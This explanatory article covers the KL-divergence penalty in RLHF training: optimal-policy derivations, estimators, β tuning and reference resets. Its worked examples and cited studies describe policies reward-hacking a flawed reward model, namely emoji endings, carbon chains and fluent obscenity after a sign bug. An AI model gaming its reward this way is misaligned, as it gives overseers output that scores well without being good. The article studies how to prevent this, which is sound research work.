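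Several groups have tried to fix the entropy bonus by applying it only to plausible tokens. Huang, Lu and colleagues count entropy only among the policy's most probable next tokens, and Jiang and colleagues do much the same at selected points in a response. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) attributes the weak results of ordinary bonuses to the huge number of possible responses and the scarcity of good ones, and it also restricts the bonus to a smaller set of tokens. These methods keep probability from spreading to the rest of the vocabulary. They would probably do little against the emoji drift, because once a policy has learned to write emojis, emojis are among its most probable tokens. A fixed standard of plausibility has to come from outside the policy being trained.

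### Over-optimisation is different from overfitting

*Reward over-optimisation* means raising the reward model's score past the point where real quality starts to fall. It resembles overfitting but requires a different test to detect. Lambert points out in *Over-Optimization and RLHF’s Bad Reputation* that overfitting shows up as a gap between performance on the training data and performance on held-out data for the same task. In over-optimisation, the policy gets better at earning the reward model's score, even on new prompts, while the score becomes a worse measure of what users want.

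The emoji policy would pass a check for overfitting. On a thousand prompts from outside its training set, it would still end its answers in emojis and score just as highly. Only a different measure of quality, such as fresh human judgements, would reveal the problem.

Overfitting the reward model to its training comparisons can still contribute. Lambert describes how researchers at the AI company Anthropic checked for this. They split their preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, optimised a policy against one and scored its outputs with both. If only the score from the reward model it was optimised against rises, the policy is exploiting quirks which that model learned from its half of the data. But if both halves lack examples of some strange kind of text, both reward models may overrate it, and the two scores will rise together.

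## How does the penalty change which responses win?

Without a penalty, the response with the highest score wins, however strange it is. With the KL penalty, the outcome also depends on the probability that the reference model assigns to each response. An invented prompt with only three possible responses shows how the score and this probability combine.

| Response | Reference probability | Score |
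|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 0.6 | 1 |
| Better answer | 0.4 | 2 |
| String of emojis | 0.000000001 | 8 |

The probabilities add up to 1 apart from rounding. The reward model mistakenly gives the emojis a score of 8, so when β is zero, the best policy writes emojis every time and gets an average score of 8.

With β at 1, the same policy does very badly. It has raised the emojis from one in a billion to certainty, which is a log-ratio of 20.7 nats, so it keeps 8 − 20.7 = −12.7 points. A policy that never changed at all would do better:

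| Policy | Average score | KL divergence (nats) | Score minus penalty, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always emojis | 8.00 | 20.72 | −12.72 |
| Always the better answer | 2.00 | 0.92 | 1.08 |
| Unchanged copy of the reference model | 1.40 | 0 | 1.40 |
| 36% plain answer, 64% better answer | 1.64 | 0.12 | 1.52 |

No policy beats the last one.

### Deriving the best policy

For a single prompt, the penalised objective is

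$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

Imagine moving a tiny amount of probability from one response to another. The objective changes with the probability of response *y* at the rate

$$r(x,y) - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \beta$$

The final −β is the same for every response, so it cancels when probability moves between two of them. What remains is the response's score minus its own penalty. If this penalised score is higher for one response than for another, moving probability towards the first improves the objective. At the optimum no such move can help, so every response must have the same penalised score. Call that common value *c*:

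$$r(x,y) - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = c$$

Solving for the policy gives π(*y* | *x*) = π_ref(*y* | *x*) · *e*^((*r* − *c*)/β). The probabilities must add up to 1, which fixes *c*, and the result is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Lambert's *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets* calls π* the "reward-tilted reference". Each response's probability under π* is its reference probability multiplied by *e*^(score/β), then divided by *Z*, the total of these products over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

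At a β of 1, the plain answer gets 0.6 × *e*¹ = 1.63, the better answer 0.4 × *e*² = 2.96, and the emojis 10⁻⁹ × *e*⁸ = 0.000003. Dividing each by their total, 4.59, gives shares of 36 per cent, 64 per cent and less than one in a million.

Training has still made the emojis 650 times as probable as they were under the reference model, the largest increase of any response. The penalty for that increase is 6.48 nats, which reduces their score from 8 to 1.52. The plain answer has become less probable, so its negative log-ratio raises its score from 1 to 1.52. The better answer also ends at 1.52. Because the scores are equal, moving probability from one response to another would not raise the average score.

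### The objective is itself a KL divergence

The derivation shows that π* is a balance point. To show that it is the best policy, rearrange its formula to express the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \ln Z(x)$$

Putting this into the objective makes the reference probabilities cancel. *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) sets out the result:

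$$J(\pi) = -\beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta \ln Z(x)$$

Because the last term doesn't depend on the policy, maximising the penalised reward means minimising the KL divergence from the policy to π*. That divergence is zero only when the two are identical, so each prompt has exactly one best policy, even when several responses tie for the top score.

This KL divergence measures how far the policy still is from its target, while the one in the penalty measures how far the policy has moved from where it started. In the example, the policy that always writes emojis is 14.2 nats from π*, which equals the gap between its score of −12.72 points and the maximum of 1.52.

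Researchers call this the *reverse* KL divergence, because it averages over samples from the policy in training. The forward version averages over samples from the target, and Lambert points out that supervised fine-tuning minimises a forward divergence, with the example responses as the target. Reverse KL penalises a policy severely for writing responses that are very unlikely under the target, but only mildly for leaving out likely ones. For example, a policy that writes only the better answer never produces a response to which π* assigns a probability of 36 per cent, yet its reverse divergence from π* is just 0.44 nats. The forward divergence would be infinite.

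### Where the protection fails

The same calculation gives the best policy for any β:

| β | Plain answer | Better answer | Emojis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 60% | 40% | one in a billion |
| 1 | 36% | 64% | less than one in a million |
| 0.5 | 17% | 83% | 0.03% |
| 0.4 | 11% | 88% | 0.7% |
| 0.3 | 2% | 44% | 54% |
| 0.2 | less than 0.001% | 0.004% | over 99.9% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Reducing β from 1 to 0.4 raises the better answer's share from 64 to 88 per cent. Reducing it further to 0.3 halves that share, and at 0.2 the share is almost zero. Someone lowering β step by step would have little warning of this drop, because the answers improve until shortly before it.

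The emojis overtake the better answer where the two have equal weight:

$$0.4\, e^{2/\beta} = 10^{-9}\, e^{8/\beta} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{6}{\beta} = \ln(4 \times 10^{8}) \approx 19.8 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \beta = \frac{6}{19.8} \approx 0.30$$

The numerator is the emojis' lead in score, and the denominator is how much less probable they are under the reference model, in nats. The ratio is 0.30 points of extra reward per nat. The penalty subtracts β points per nat, so the emojis win whenever β is below 0.30.

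Errors in the reward therefore matter much more than the text's exact probability. If the reward model overrated the emojis by another 6 points, the crossover would double to 0.61. Bringing it back to about 0.30 would require the reference probability to fall from one in a billion to less than one in 10¹⁷. A value of β that works with one reward model may be far too weak for another whose scores spread more widely, because doubling every score has the same effect on π* as halving β. Ziegler and colleagues partly addressed this by rescaling their reward model's scores to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on text from the starting model. That fixes the scale for ordinary text but doesn't limit the error for strange text.

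The gradual drift described earlier, in which a policy adds one emoji at a time, can survive a penalty for the same reason. Each emoji added half a point of reward and about 3.9 nats of divergence, or 0.13 points per nat. A β of 0.2 would limit emoji endings to 20 per cent of responses. At 0.05, the value in Huang and colleagues' summarisation runs, 99.8 per cent of responses would end in an emoji, and adding a second would bring the same net gain.

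Long stretches of gibberish are easier to stop, because the log-ratio adds up over tokens. If the reference model gives each of 24 nonsense tokens a probability of one in a thousand, a policy that writes them every time has a total log-ratio of 166 nats, which is a penalty of 8.3 points at a β of 0.05. This is probably why such small values of β can keep text readable. The calculation assumes that each token stays improbable given the ones before it, which may not be true of repetition, since even the reference model may give a high probability to another emoji after ten identical ones.

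Zhao (2026) notes in *From Approximation to Emergence* that the penalty rules out only responses with a reference probability of exactly zero, and that language models seldom give any token a probability of zero. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes from the same fact that a penalised policy cannot collapse onto a single response, because every response keeps some probability. This is strictly true, but at a β of 0.2 the better answer appears about once in 27,000 samples, which a user couldn't tell from collapse. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the penalty more realistically, as opposing the pressure to collapse and needing careful tuning to succeed. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, go further and trace the loss of variety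 to the target itself, because with a weak penalty the policy that maximises the objective may be a collapsed one.

A real run may also stop well short of π*. Ziegler and colleagues could check this in their sentiment experiment because they knew the exact reward. They estimated the best possible policy's reward by drawing many continuations from the starting model and weighting each by *e*^(*r*/β). After PPO had trained on 2 million continuations, its policies still got clearly less reward than this estimate at the same KL divergence, and longer training closed most of the gap. The estimate worked only at modest divergences. At larger divergences, the best policy produces text that the starting model almost never writes, and the team could not draw enough samples to find it.

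### Three purposes and a Bayesian reading

Ziegler and colleagues gave three reasons for including the penalty. It acts as an entropy bonus, which preserves variety. It also stops the policy from moving too far from text where the reward model is valid. In their story-continuation tasks, where labellers judged only the style, it was part of the task definition.

An entropy bonus would serve the first purpose without a reference model, but in the example a bonus with a strength of 1 gives the emojis 99.7 per cent of the probability. The second purpose exists only because reward models make mistakes. The third would remain even with a perfect reward model, because a flawless measure of cheerfulness doesn't measure whether a sentence follows from the one before.

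Korbak and colleagues offer a single account of all three, based on Bayesian inference. This method starts with a prior probability for each possibility, multiplies it by a factor for how well the possibility fits the evidence, and rescales the results to add up to 1. The formula for π* has the same structure. The reference model supplies the prior, *e*^(*r*/β) is the evidence factor, and π* is the posterior, meaning the updated probabilities.

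In the example, the prior odds of the better answer against the plain one are 2 to 3. The better answer scores one point more. At a β of 1, that multiplies the odds by 2.7 and gives posterior odds of 1.8 to 1, the same 64 and 36 per cent as before. The prior odds of the emojis against the better answer are one to 400 million. Their six-point lead multiplies those odds by 403, which is strong evidence but far too little to overcome the prior odds. On this reading, β sets how much a point of reward counts as evidence. At a β of 0.2, one point multiplies the odds by 148.

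Korbak and colleagues use this to separate two questions that reinforcement learning combines: which distribution developers want, and how to get a model close to it. PPO with a penalty is one answer to the second question, and another is to sample several responses from the unchanged starting model and discard the unacceptable ones. The distinction helps diagnose failures. If emojis take over at a β of 0.2, the target is wrong, and a better optimiser would only reach the emojis sooner. In the gap that Ziegler and colleagues measured, the target may be fine, but training has not reached it.

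They also argue that RLHF works because of the divergence, not the reward maximisation. Maximising reward alone makes the model collapse, while some methods outside reinforcement learning that minimise a divergence from a target distribution give comparable results. They conclude that reinforcement learning is a poor framework for fine-tuning language models.

The weak point in this account is the prior. Developers use the SFT model as the reference because they already have it, and its probabilities reflect what people wrote in its training data. Suppose the third response were an elegant proof that deserved its score of 8. The arithmetic would be the same, and at a β of 1 the policy would write the proof less than once in a million attempts. Treating improbable text as suspect makes sense when the text is a string of emojis, but much less sense when the aim is to find something the starting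 model rarely produces. Someone who wants variety could also reward it directly instead of relying on the starting model's variety.

Korbak and colleagues also acknowledge that the Bayesian view gives little help in choosing β. They add that it does not explain a pattern researchers at Anthropic found, in which the reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during training.

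### A frozen copy for melodies

Ziegler and colleagues took the penalty from earlier work on music. In *Sequence Tutor* (2016), Jaques, Gu and colleagues trained a small recurrent neural network on 30,000 songs to predict the next note of a melody. They then used reinforcement learning to make it follow rules of music theory, such as staying in key and repeating motifs. Because the rules described good music incompletely, the team kept a fixed copy of the original network and penalised divergence from it. They drew on KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent maximises its reward minus a penalty for departing from a prior policy.

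For comparison, one network was trained on the rules alone. The fixed copy gave its notes an average log probability of −3.65, which corresponds to a probability of 0.026, about the same as picking at random from the 38 possible actions at each step. By this measure, the network had kept nothing of what it learned from real songs. Networks that used the fixed copy during training stayed closer to the songs, and listeners rated their melodies above those of the original network. The listening test left out the network trained on rules alone, so the experiment doesn't show how listeners would have rated its melodies.

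One of the three methods Jaques and colleagues tried used only half of the KL penalty, adding the fixed copy's log probability to the reward but leaving out the entropy term. In the three-response example with a β of 1, a policy trained this way would always write the better answer, which has the highest total at 2 + ln 0.4, and never the plain answer or the emojis. Jaques and colleagues restored some variety to their network by sampling its notes at random according to their estimated values. Listeners rated its melodies about as highly as those from one of the two methods with the full penalty.

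A reference model also passes on its faults. In the original network's output, 63 per cent of notes belonged to excessively repeated stretches. Staying close to that network could hardly fix this, and the team used a separate penalty of −100 for repetition. In a second experiment, on designing molecules, they found that the model could exploit the reward by writing long chains of carbon atoms, such as "CCCCC". They blocked this with another hand-written penalty. A divergence penalty would have done little to discourage these chains, because carbon was also highly probable under the original network.

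### What the reversed signs showed

The bug at OpenAI that reversed both the reward and the penalty was close to a natural experiment on these two halves of the objective. The policy wrote fluent, sexually explicit text, which seems puzzling at first because a reversed penalty should push the policy away from natural language.

*The true story of how GPT-2 became maximally lewd*, a video script on the forum LessWrong, suggests an explanation, while noting that OpenAI never published the exact details. Write ℓ for the log-ratio, so that the intended total is *r* − βℓ. Reversing the sign of the whole total gives −*r* + βℓ, which rewards both bad text and distance from the reference model, and would normally end in gibberish. But if the same mistake also reversed the penalty inside the total, the two reversals of the penalty cancelled:

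$$-(r + \beta\ell) = -r - \beta\ell$$

The penalty then worked as usual, but the reward still had the wrong sign. The best policy for this objective is proportional to π_ref(*y* | *x*) · *e*^(−*r*/β), so low-scoring responses now win, but only among those that are reasonably probable under the reference model.

Adding two terrible responses to the example, each with a score of −12, shows the effect. One is a fluent obscene passage with a reference probability of one in 10,000, and the other is gibberish with a reference probability of one in a billion. With the reward reversed and β at 1, the obscene passage gets 98 per cent of the probability and the gibberish gets about one part in 100,000. Their rewards are equal, so this difference comes entirely from the reference model.

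OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019) describes the result of the bug as "not gibberish but maximally bad output". The earlier sentiment runs gave readable prose with a penalty and gibberish without one. Together, these results suggest that the penalty determines whether the text resembles language and the reward determines its content. The penalty was working, but it did not correct the reversed reward. If anything, it made the outcome worse, because the policy produced fluent obscenity rather than useless nonsense.

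As an experiment, it has obvious gaps, since it was a single unplanned run and used human judgements, while the run without a penalty used a sentiment classifier. OpenAI proposed a remedy outside the objective, a mechanism that would have let any labeller halt the training. It was modelled on the Andon cord in Toyota's factories, which any worker can pull to stop the production line.

### Why a limit on each step is not enough

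A fixed reference model is still useful in PPO because clipping restrains the policy within each update but does not prevent drift over many updates. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) describes the purpose of clipping as preventing drastic drift during single updates.

The formula for π* makes this precise. Suppose that each update solves the penalised problem exactly, but measures divergence from the policy as it stood one update earlier, and that the penalty is very strong, with a β of 20. The first update gives a policy proportional to π_ref · *e*^(*r*/20). The second starts from there and multiplies by *e*^(*r*/20) again. After *n* updates,

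$$\pi_n(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,n\, r(x,y)/20}$$

After *n* updates, the policy is the one that would be best under a fixed reference model with a β of 20/*n*. A single run therefore matches each row of the β table in turn, reaching the row for a β of 1 after 20 updates and the row for 0.5 after 40. The emojis become as likely as the better answer at update 66, and by update 100 they have over 99.9 per cent of the probability. Each update moves the policy at most about 0.01 nats from the previous one, but the policy ends up 20.7 nats from where it started.

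Researchers in KL control had already used both kinds of anchor. Jaques and colleagues explain that an earlier algorithm, Ψ-learning, used the previous iteration's policy as its prior, which makes the updates cautious but still solves the original, unpenalised reinforcement learning problem. They kept the prior fixed instead. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* describes the same kind of steady movement without any anchor. Under idealised learning dynamics, the log ratio of two outcomes' probabilities changes linearly.

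PPO's clip works on individual tokens and doesn't match this idealised update exactly, but the results are similar. If a token's probability rises by 20 per cent with each batch, the edge of the usual clipping range, it goes from one in a billion to one half in 110 batches. By comparison, Ziegler and colleagues trained their sentiment policies for about 1,950 batches.

The clip also doesn't enforce its range strictly. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the clip estimates the change in the policy from one sampled token at a time, which is noisy. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) likewise finds that PPO cannot enforce a strict limit, and adds a separate penalty for moving away from the original model to keep text fluent. Even a perfect clip would leave the larger problem, which is that its starting point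 moves with the policy.

With a fixed reference model, the penalty on the emojis grows as they become more probable. At a β of 1, the penalty cancels their advantage once they are 650 times as probable as at the start, and further training leaves their probability there. A limit on each step controls only how fast the policy changes. Developers can use it to keep the policy close to its starting point if they also limit the number of steps, but then they have to know when to stop. In the idealised run above, stopping after 20 updates gives exactly the same policy as a fixed reference model with a β of 1.

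## How is the penalty computed, and which model serves as the reference?

In practice, a training program estimates the KL penalty from sampled responses, one token at a time.

### One training step

Lambert gives the core of the calculation in a few lines of code. The policy writes a response one token at a time. The program then runs the finished text through both the policy and the reference model. Each model can compute the probabilities of all the tokens in a single pass because the tokens are already known. For every token, the program subtracts the reference model's log probability from the policy's and multiplies the difference by β. The reward model gives the same text one score, which the program adds at the end token.

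Here is the calculation for a three-token response with a score of 2 and a β of 0.05:

| Token | Policy probability | Reference probability | Log-ratio | Penalty | Reward for this token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.125 | 1.39 | 0.069 | −0.069 |
| Second | 0.8 | 0.9 | −0.12 | −0.006 | 0.006 |
| End token | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.020 | 2 − 0.020 = 1.980 |
| Whole response | 0.36 | 0.0675 | 1.67 | 0.084 | 1.916 |

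The second token gets a tiny bonus because the policy assigns it a lower probability than the reference model does. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as the usual arrangement, with the score given at the end and the penalty spread over the tokens.

The total would be the same if the program subtracted the whole penalty at the end, but PPO also uses the position of each token's penalty. It bases a token's advantage on the rewards from that token onwards, which add up to 1.916 for the first token and 1.986 for the second. The second token's sum leaves out the first token's penalty because the second token had no influence on it.

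Huang and colleagues switch off dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training. With dropout on, a model gives the same token a different probability on each pass, so the penalty would include that noise as well as real drift. They also give a fixed score of −1 to any response without an end token, because the reward model's score is meaningless for such responses.

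### The cost of a second model

A model with 7 billion parameters, stored at 2 bytes each, takes 14 GB of memory. A reference model of that size needs little more because it isn't trained, while the policy also needs room for its gradients and optimiser state. But PPO may already have a reward model and a value model in memory. For their 6.9-billion-parameter runs, Huang and colleagues moved the reference and reward models from GPU memory to the computer's main memory.

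The reference model also takes time to run. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) notes that it only needs forward passes but has to process every response in full, which can take a lot of compute at scale.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, can remove the need for a second copy. It freezes each chosen weight matrix *W* of the starting model and trains two much smaller matrices beside it, so that the layer computes

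$$h_{\text{out}} = (W + s\,BA)\,h_{\text{in}}$$

where *s* is a fixed scaling factor. If *W* is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds 16.8 million numbers, while *A* and *B* with a rank of 8 hold about 66,000 between them. All the training is in *BA*. A program that skips this term gets the starting model back exactly, so one set of large weights can serve as both policy and reference. This works only if the reference is the model to which the developers attached the adapters.

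Sun, Gupta and Iyyer (2023), in *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization*, used LoRA to run PPO on the 7-billion-parameter model LLaMA with two GPUs instead of eight. The saving came from training only 0.2 per cent of the parameters, as their code still kept a separate reference model on the second GPU. Switching off the adapters to obtain the reference model would have saved about another 14 GB.

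### Three ways to estimate the divergence

The log-ratio is the simplest estimate of the KL divergence, but a noisy one. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* points out that even an average over samples can come out negative. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, described two alternatives with less noise. Write *u* for the reference model's probability of a sampled token divided by the policy's. The three estimators are

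$$k_1 = -\ln u, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\ln u)^2, \qquad k_3 = u - 1 - \ln u$$

For the first token in the table, *u* is 0.125/0.5 = 0.25, and the estimators give 1.39, 0.96 and 0.64. These values differ for a single token, but each estimator's average over many samples is what matters.

Both k1 and k3 average to exactly the KL divergence over the policy's own samples. The extra term in k3, *u* − 1, averages to zero because weighting π_ref/π by π leaves π_ref, which adds up to 1. This term also cancels much of the noise, and k3 is never negative. The average of k2 differs slightly from the KL divergence, which makes k2 a *biased* estimator.

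Suppose that only two tokens are possible and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5. The standard deviation, in brackets, measures how much an estimate varies from one sampled token to the next:

| Policy | True KL | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.020 | 0.020 (0.199) | 0.020 (0.004) | 0.020 (0.005) |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.368 | 0.368 (0.659) | 0.285 (0.337) | 0.368 (0.674) |

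When the trained model is close to the reference model, k3 is about 36 times less noisy than k1. When the two are further apart, k3 loses this advantage, because it is 2.39 for the rare second token and 0.14 for the common one. The bias of k2 also becomes noticeable at that distance.

According to PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, the k3 estimate is unbiased only for tokens sampled from the current policy. Responses from an older version of the policy do not meet this condition.

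### Penalty in the reward or in the loss

Training depends on the gradient of the KL divergence, or how it changes as the parameters change, more than on its value. An estimator whose average equals the KL divergence can still give the wrong gradient.

Changing the parameters affects the average divergence by altering both the estimate for each sampled token and how often the policy samples that token. The full gradient includes both effects, but the usual programs compute only one. If the penalty is part of the reward, as in the worked step above, the program treats it as a fixed number and makes heavily penalised tokens less frequent. If the penalty is part of the *loss*, the quantity that the optimiser minimises, the program differentiates the estimate and ignores the change in frequency.

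Putting k1 in the reward gives the correct gradient, because the effect this placement leaves out is zero on average. Putting k1 in the loss pushes down the probability of every sampled token. Common tokens get many small pushes and rare tokens a few large ones, and these cancel out on average, so the penalty only adds noise.

The table gives the slope of each version of the penalty for the policy with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, meaning how fast the penalty appears to rise as the log odds of the common token increase. A positive slope pushes the policy back towards the reference model. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained language models with all four versions in *A Comedy of Estimators*, and the last column gives their results.

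| Version | Slope (correct value 0.198) | Training |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | 0.198 | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | 0 | Unstable |
| k3 in the reward | −0.202 | Collapsed |
| k3 in the loss | 0.400 | Stable |

The negative slope means that k3 in the reward pushes this policy away from the reference model. It penalises the rare token by 2.39 and the common one by 0.14, so training makes the rare token even rarer. When k3 is in the loss, its slope is too steep but still moves the policy toward the reference model. Shah and colleagues show that this slope resembles the gradient of the forward KL divergence at each token, and that divergence is also smallest when the two models agree.

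The main runs trained two open language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on competition mathematics with a verifiable reward, using β values of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. With k3 in the reward, both models collapsed partly or completely at every β. With k1 in the loss, Llama was unstable at all but one.

Of the two stable versions, k1 in the reward gave better models than k3 in the loss. At a β of 0.05, Qwen scored 6.21 per cent higher in relative terms on mathematics and 19.06 per cent higher on college physics, chemistry and biology. Llama gained more on mathematics, at 15.94 per cent, than on the sciences, at 3.65 per cent, so the advantage was not consistently larger on new subjects.

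This matters because k3 in the loss is very common. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1, popularised it. GRPO computes a response's advantage from the other responses to the same prompt. Developers can switch to k1 in the reward by changing one or two settings in several popular training libraries.

The gradient probably doesn't fully explain these results. Shah and colleagues also trained asynchronously, using responses from a policy several updates old. None of the four versions gives an unbiased gradient in that setting, yet the same two stayed stable, while runs with no penalty did not. The team also measured entropy and forward KL divergence during training, but neither directly explained why k1 in the reward did better.

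An earlier result also fits poorly. Sun and colleagues put each of the three estimators in the reward and compared the resulting policies with an older OpenAI model. Language models acting as judges preferred the policy's answers 46.7 per cent of the time with k1, 47.1 per cent with k2 and 49.0 per cent with k3, and the k3 policy did not collapse. The small β (0.02), the short training (about 100 steps) and the use of LoRA, which limits how far a policy can move, may have hidden the problem. A run with no penalty scored 48.2 per cent, so the choice of estimator made little difference.

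### How developers set β

Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds could end at quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore chose a target divergence and let a controller adjust β after each batch:

$$\beta_{\text{new}} = \beta_{\text{old}} \times (1 + 0.1\,e), \qquad e = \frac{\text{measured divergence}}{\text{target divergence}} - 1$$

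Here *e* is the relative error, which the controller limits to between −0.2 and 0.2. With a target of 10 nats and a measured divergence of 11, the error is 0.1 and β rises by 1 per cent. At 15 nats the error would be 0.5, but the limit reduces it to 0.2, so β rises by 2 per cent. Because β can't change by more than 2 per cent per batch, doubling it takes at least 35 batches, a small part of a run of about 1,950.

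They used the controller when people judged story continuations, with a target of 6 nats for vivid description and 10 nats for positive sentiment. For summaries, they fixed β at 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts.

The controller also adapts β to the scale of the reward model's scores. But someone still has to choose the target KL divergence, and the right value depends on how far the policy can move from the reference model before the reward model becomes inaccurate.

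According to Lambert, practitioners have since returned to a small fixed β, or to no penalty in many recipes with verifiable rewards. The open-instruct library uses a β of 0.05 and applies the penalty in the loss, and the TRL library has deleted its adaptive controller. Values of β are comparable only between recipes that use the same reward scale and form of penalty. Shah and colleagues used 0.005 in their asynchronous runs, where a correct answer earned a reward of at most 1.

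### Replacing the reference during training

*Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) calls the SFT model the de facto standard reference and argues that the field has neglected the question of which model to use. Shah and colleagues instead used the model each run started from, and some developers change the reference during training.

Some methods update the reference model during training because a fixed one can hold back a policy that has improved. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the problem for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on human comparisons without a separate reward model. As the policy improves, its log-ratios grow until the penalty dominates and blocks further progress. One remedy is to move the reference model part of the way towards the policy at regular intervals. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) uses a similar moving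 average in reinforcement learning.

A *reference reset* replaces the reference model with a copy of the current policy. *ARMOR* (2026) reports that resetting every 80, 120 or 160 steps led to higher performance than training without resets. Starting from a reference checkpoint taken after performance had dropped still led to an improvement, but starting from the best checkpoint led to a much higher peak.

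With a flawed reward model, resets look dangerous on paper. If training converges before each reset, every round multiplies the probabilities by *e*^(*r*/β) again and rescales them, just as each update did in the earlier run without a fixed reference model. After *n* rounds, the policy is therefore the best one for a single round with a penalty of β/*n*. In the earlier example with a plain answer, a better answer and a string of emojis, resets at a β of 1 would have this effect:

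| Rounds | Equivalent β | Plain answer | Better answer | Emojis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 36% | 64% | less than one in a million |
| 2 | 0.5 | 17% | 83% | 0.03% |
| 3 | 0.33 | 6% | 81% | 13% |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.04% | 1.5% | 98.5% |

If the reward model still overrates emojis, they dominate the responses by the fourth round. The KL divergence from the latest reference model is only 1.9 nats, so the curve developers usually watch would look harmless, even though the divergence from the original model is 20.3 nats.

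### Why resets can beat a weaker penalty

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) found that resets did better than a lower β in a test on summaries of Reddit posts, although the algebra above suggests that developers could lower β instead of resetting.

They used a large reward model, the gold reward, to label about 278,000 pairs of summaries, then trained a smaller reward model on those labels. They trained the policies against the smaller model only, and used the gold reward to measure how often the policies' summaries beat the reference summaries in the dataset. Most runs with resets replaced the reference model every 200 steps.

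| Policy | After SFT | Fixed reference | With resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Resets improved three of the four policies by 8 to 16 percentage points and made almost no difference to the fourth. The team had tuned β separately for the runs with and without resets.

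For Pythia 1B, they also compared a run that used a β of 0.3 with resets to one that used a fixed β of 0.06. According to the algebra, the two should match after five rounds. They did reach similar scores from the smaller reward model at about that point, but the gold reward was clearly higher with resets. No fixed β did as well as resets. Dividing β by 2, then 3 and so on, while keeping the original reference model, worked better than a constant β but still did worse than resets.

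The algebra describes only where fully converged training would end, not which of many possible policies a real run reaches on the way. Two policies can earn the same learned score but differ greatly in real quality. Ackermann and colleagues argue that resets lead training to policies in *flat* regions, where small changes to the parameters barely change the reward, and that reward models are more accurate there.

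Their argument starts from similar responses. If true quality changes only gradually from one response to the next, a reward model that scores two near-identical responses very differently must be wrong about at least one of them. A sharp peak in the learned reward is therefore likely to be an error. Suppose that true scores differ by at most *d* between similar responses, and that a fraction *p* of the policy's response pairs are similar but have learned scores more than *K* apart. The reward model's loss then exceeds the lowest possible loss by at least

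$$2\,\big(\sigma(K) - \sigma(d)\big)^2\, p$$

whenever *K* is larger than *d*. With *K* = 4, *d* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.1, this comes to 0.026.

Measurements from a Pythia 1B run agree with the argument. After each reset, the length of the gradient jumped and the reward rose quickly. Once the reward levelled off, the gradient shrank. The team measured flatness as the largest fall in reward across 32 random changes to the parameters, and this fall shrank too. The reward model's loss on the policy's current summaries also fell, so each reset started a new round from a policy whose summaries the reward model scored more accurately. This would explain why longer rounds generally worked better, though they took more computation.

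The proof assumes that responses vary continuously and that the distance between them can be measured, which doesn't neatly fit text. Ackermann and colleagues also warn that a reward model can be wrong over a flat region. If it overrated every long string of emojis by about the same amount, adding or removing one emoji would hardly change the score, so flatness would not protect against the error.

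Resets were less successful on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, where GPT-4.1 nano supplied the preferences and judged the results. The team also tested *gradient regularisation* there, which rewards flatness directly and needs no reference model. It maximises

$$J(\theta) - \gamma\,\lVert \nabla_\theta J(\theta) \rVert^2$$

where *J* is the expected learned reward and γ sets the strength. To estimate the effect of the second term, the program computes the gradient, moves the parameters a tiny distance along it, computes the gradient again and compares the two. This raised the time for an update from 60 to 150 milliseconds in one experiment, where generating the responses took 7.4 seconds.

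| Method | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty, fixed reference | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty with resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
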